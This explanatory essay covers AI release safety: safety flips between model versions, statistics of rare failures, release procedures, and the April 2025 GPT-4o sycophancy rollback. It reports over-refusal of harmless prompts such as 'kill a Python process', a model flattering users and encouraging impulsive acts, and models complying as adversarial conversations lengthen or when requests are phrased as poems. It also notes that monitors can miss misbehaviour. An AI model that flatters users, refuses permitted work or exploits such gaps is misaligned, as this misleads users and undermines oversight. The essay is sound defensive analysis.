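The code is more lenient about the reference model. A model qualifies if it has passed the full assessment. It also qualifies, without the inspection in step 1, if it was on the market before the code came out in July 2025 and the signatory knows it well and has no other reason to think the risk unacceptable. If the reference model later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another one or to assess the new model fully. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's flagship for less than two months, so a successor could be launched and replaced within that period.

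### Forty new failures in a safer model

Suppose testers send the same 5,000 harmful requests to both models. The old model refuses 4,900 of them and the new one 4,950.

| | New model refuses | New model complies |
|---|---|---|
| Old model refuses | 4,860 | 40 (safety flips) |
| Old model complies | 90 (repairs) | 10 |

The refusal rate rises from 98% to 99%, so the number of failures halves. But 40 of the new model's 50 failures are on requests that the old model refused. From the two rates alone, the developer could tell only that there were between 0 and 50 safety flips.

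The new model's lower average rate of harmful answers helps most against casual misuse. Somebody who tries 100 of these requests at random has an 87% chance of getting at least one harmful answer from the old model and a 64% chance from the new one. With 500 requests, the chance is over 99% for either model. A hostile user needs only one request that works, and can then repeat it or post it for others.

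The 90 repairs make up for the 40 flips only if they prevent as much harm as the flips cause. If most of the repairs stop the model from writing insults, but two of the flips lead it to give usable help with a weapon, the update has made the model more dangerous.

Forty safety flips is high for an update like this. If the two models' failures were independent, we would expect 49, and in ordinary updates of image classifiers the negative flip rate was typically about 30% of the independent rate. That ratio would give about 15 flips here. The ratio for refusals may be different, but even 15 flips would give a hostile user plenty to exploit.

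### What training and testing can miss

A developer might try to prevent safety flips by adding the old model's 4,900 refusals to the training data as behaviour to preserve. This constrains the new model directly only on those requests. Angioni and colleagues prove a guarantee that extends to new inputs, but it assumes that these are drawn independently from the same source as the training examples, and an attacker doesn't choose requests at random. The researchers also recommend tolerating a small rate of regressions on the training examples because this lowers the error on new ones. This tolerance is reasonable for ordinary pictures but less so for requests about nerve agents.

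A test may miss rare failures. If a model fails on none of 5,000 randomly chosen requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.06%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 600 failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

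To get more information from a small test, Jones and colleagues estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. A query that the model almost always refuses may still have a probability of one in a million. If *n* users each send one query, with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

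Most of this risk usually comes from the few worst queries, so the method forecasts how bad the worst query will be in a much larger set. It relies on extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually high and low values. Under fairly general conditions, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log *p* for the worst query by roughly the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 succeeds once in a million attempts and the worst in 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000. On a scale of powers of ten, −log *p* has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. The forecast continues the pattern:

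| Number of queries | −log *p* of the worst query | Chance that it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

The real method fits the pattern to the ten worst queries in the test. Jones and colleagues tried it on two Claude models and their base models, using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast the risk at 90,000 queries from a test of 900, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all settings, about a third of the forecasts for the worst query were too low, which could give a developer false confidence.

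The method could reveal that a successor has a worse tail than its predecessor even if both pass every case in an ordinary test. But it assumes that users will send the same kinds of query as the testers, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword, which only approximates the chance of useful help. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes several newer methods for estimating rare behaviour. Automated red teaming searches for inputs that cause a failure but doesn't estimate how often ordinary use would cause one.

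Tests that use single questions miss failures that develop over a long conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that models which refused at first became much more likely to comply as a hostile user kept the conversation going.

A successor can also inherit faults that nobody has noticed. For example, the old model might comply with harmful requests written as poems, while the test contains no poems. Training the new model to match the old one would tend to preserve this weakness, and adding poems to the test later would show no safety flips, because both versions would fail. Focal distillation could make this worse, because it gives extra weight to the old model's successes, including any harmful answer that a labeller mistakenly marked as acceptable. The extra weight follows from the loss function, but Angioni and colleagues did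 not measure inherited safety faults. The nearest evidence is Caciolai and colleagues' test with deliberately wrong labels for spoken requests, which had mixed results.

### Reasons for more confidence

Some safety flips are due to chance. In Xu and Wu's tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, only about half of the negative flips seen in single answers were reliable declines in performance. The same is plausibly true of refusals, but their study didn't test this.

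Attributing a flip to chance is also less reassuring in a safety test than in an accuracy test. Suppose each version gives a harmful answer to a certain request 5% of the time. If testers ask each version once, they have about a 5% chance of recording a safety flip, even though the update changed nothing. But a user who asks either version 50 times has a 92% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. The flip is not evidence against the update, but it does show that the old model was approved with an undetected fault.

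A stronger reply is that refusal may be a general disposition. If a model has learned to recognise harmful purposes and refuse to serve them, its behaviour on 5,000 requests is strong evidence of how it will respond to the next one, much stronger than if it had learned separate answers to separate requests.

There is some evidence that refusals generalise. Al Hasan and Biswas report that Llama 2 refused to explain how to "kill a Python process", which means stopping a computer program. Probably nobody trained the model to refuse this question, so it must have extended the refusal from other cases. But it seems to have done so because of the word "kill". A refusal that depends on wording could fail when somebody makes a harmful request in harmless words.

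Al Hasan and Biswas found safety behaviour fairly stable within model families and suggest that one version is reasonably representative of the others, but their detailed results vary more than this implies. Llama 3 refused 17.1% of harmless prompts about social groups, about twice the rate of Llama 3.1 and more than twice that of Llama 2. Refusals also became much rarer in the newer GPT and Claude models that Ford and colleagues tested. These results suggest that model families have a general tendency in their safety behaviour, which developers can change with each round of training, but they don't show that a successor will refuse the same prompts as its predecessor.

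The measured rate of unsafe answers also depends on the judge. One of Al Hasan and Biswas's judge models rated Llama 3.1's answers unsafe for 0.11% of the hateful prompts, and the other did so for 1.12%. On 5,000 requests, those rates would mean about 6 and 56 unsafe answers. One of the researchers checked 50 disagreements by hand and reportedly agreed with one judge in 47 cases and the other in 41. The two figures can't both be right if the judges gave different verdicts in every case.

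Developers who hold a model's weights have another reason for confidence, because they can repeat the safety training and the inspection for each version. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra through an alignment evaluation that could have blocked even internal use, and it canceled a release because of its tests of GPT-6.1 Astra. These cases are direct evidence that a fresh inspection can stop a bad model, but they don't show how many bad models get through. A developer who relies on fresh inspection has also given up the original argument, since the new model's approval no longer depends on the old one's.

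### What can carry over

Much of the work behind the old model's approval is still useful.

| Part of the old assessment | Use for the successor | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Test requests | Send them to both versions | Whether they have entered the new model's training data |
| Scoring rules and judge models | Apply the same ones to both versions | Whether people agree with the judge about the new model's answers |
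| Known weak points and old jailbreaks | Start the search for failures there | Whether the new model has other weak points |
| Filters and monitors around the model | Keep them running | Whether they detect the new model's failures |
| The verdict that the model is safe enough | None | Everything it depends on |

Under the EU code, a developer does not have to repeat the parts of a model's earlier assessments that are still appropriate, but must complete the full process before putting a model on the market.

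The verdict on a model can't carry over to its successor because it applies to one set of weights, with particular abilities and safeguards. Even an unchanged failure may become more serious. In the example, both versions comply with ten requests. If one asks for help breaking into a computer network, a weak model might give a useless answer where a strong model's would work. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the level of hacking ability the company calls Critical, so a failure that was tolerable in Sol might not have been in Astra.

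Monitors also need scrutiny, because one that worked well for Sol could miss more misbehaviour in Astra, whose written reasoning revealed less about misbehaviour than Sol's did.

### A release procedure

These findings suggest the following procedure for a developer that still has the old model:

1. **Fix the critical cases before training.** Draw them from the written rules for the model's behaviour, past incidents and known attacks. For each case, write down what counts as a safe response and how serious a failure would be. Keep some cases away from the people who train the model, and set the limits for step 4 now, before anybody has seen results.
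2. **Ask both versions every question repeatedly.** The number of repetitions should depend on the severity. If 300 answers to a request are all safe, the chance of a harmful answer is probably below 1%. It takes about 3,000 safe answers to bring that limit down to 0.1%.
3. **List every safety flip.** People should read the answers, because judge models disagree about borderline cases. The list should also include requests on which both versions fail.
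4. **Apply a separate limit to each level of severity.** One overall limit would let many trivial repairs offset a dangerous new failure.
5. **Test with new cases.** Testers should attack the new model directly, hold long conversations with it and try requests that only its new abilities make dangerous. Their doubts should count even if the scores are good.
6. **Release, restrict or withhold the model.** Keep the old version ready in case users find a failure that the testers missed.

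In the example, suppose the testers confirm all 40 safety flips and sort them by severity. The limits are only illustrations.

| Severity | Limit | Safety flips | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical, such as help with a weapon that could kill many people | 0 | 2 | Withhold the model, or block the subject completely |
| Serious, such as help with fraud | 5 | 8 | Retrain, or restrict access |
| Minor, such as insults | 40 | 30 | Accept |

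With a single limit of 50, the model would have passed.

If the developer adds the ten critical and serious flips to the training data, the next version will probably refuse those exact requests. Those refusals would be poor evidence that it will refuse similar requests, so the testers need new cases on the same subjects. The developer could also send requests on risky subjects to the old model, if that model handles them safely and a router can recognise them reliably.

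The procedure can't prove that a model is safe. It is also expensive, because asking both versions each of 200 critical questions 3,000 times means generating 1.2 million answers. A developer might start with fewer repetitions and then concentrate on the questions that produced any unsafe answer, but this would make rare failures easier to miss.

### Developers' release rules

The last step of the procedure closely resembles the EU code. A signatory may release a model only after judging its risks acceptable, with a safety margin in case tests are weak or people get around the safeguards. Otherwise the signatory must restrict, withhold or recall the model as necessary, add protections and assess the risks again. Testers must try at least as hard to bring out dangerous behaviour as the relevant attackers would, and the suggested minimum testing time for most risks is 20 business days. However,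 the comparison with a reference model uses benchmark scores, so two models with equal scores could meet that condition and still fail on different requests.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases its thresholds on what a model can do. OpenAI says a model with High capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. An internal advisory group reviews the safeguards, and the company's leadership decides. The Decoder reports that the framework also introduced testing that can keep up with frequent updates, and lets OpenAI reopen an assessment when new evidence appears. OpenAI has published a separate summary of its practices for the EU code, the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

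Capability thresholds of this kind can miss safety flips, because a successor can stay at the same level of capability and still start complying with requests that its predecessor refused. The thresholds do help in deciding how much a failure matters, and so how strict the limits in step 4 should be.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses Risk Reports, which can undergo outside review. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of an earlier version of the policy, these reports explain why the company went ahead with a model. If the decision rests partly on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. This precaution is sensible because an argument about added risk can make a model look acceptable without showing that it is safe. Outside review is mandatory only when a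 model passes a very high capability threshold and Anthropic has removed significant parts of the report before publication.

Final decisions therefore rest largely with the developers. Jackson approved of OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra but argued that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

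According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial on its own. One change rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

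The new version had gone through four kinds of check:

| Check | Result | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test sets | Generally good | None of the release tests tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Did not block the release | They focused mainly on harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the positive data from users |
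| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version | Approval doesn't distinguish good answers from flattery |

The user trial was a particularly weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would tend to do well in it.

Comparing the two versions case by case on OpenAI's existing tests would probably not have revealed the problem either, because the tests lacked suitable cases. OpenAI had reason to write some. Its staff had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the document had a whole section on the subject. The procedure therefore draws its critical cases from written rules as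 well as from past failures.

The published capability thresholds didn't help because they apply to abilities that could lead to severe harm, and flattery isn't one of them. OpenAI had updated these thresholds, part of its Preparedness Framework, nine days before the release began. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement.

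By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the model's flattery, and on Monday it began returning users to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this because it still had that version and ran the model on computers it controlled.
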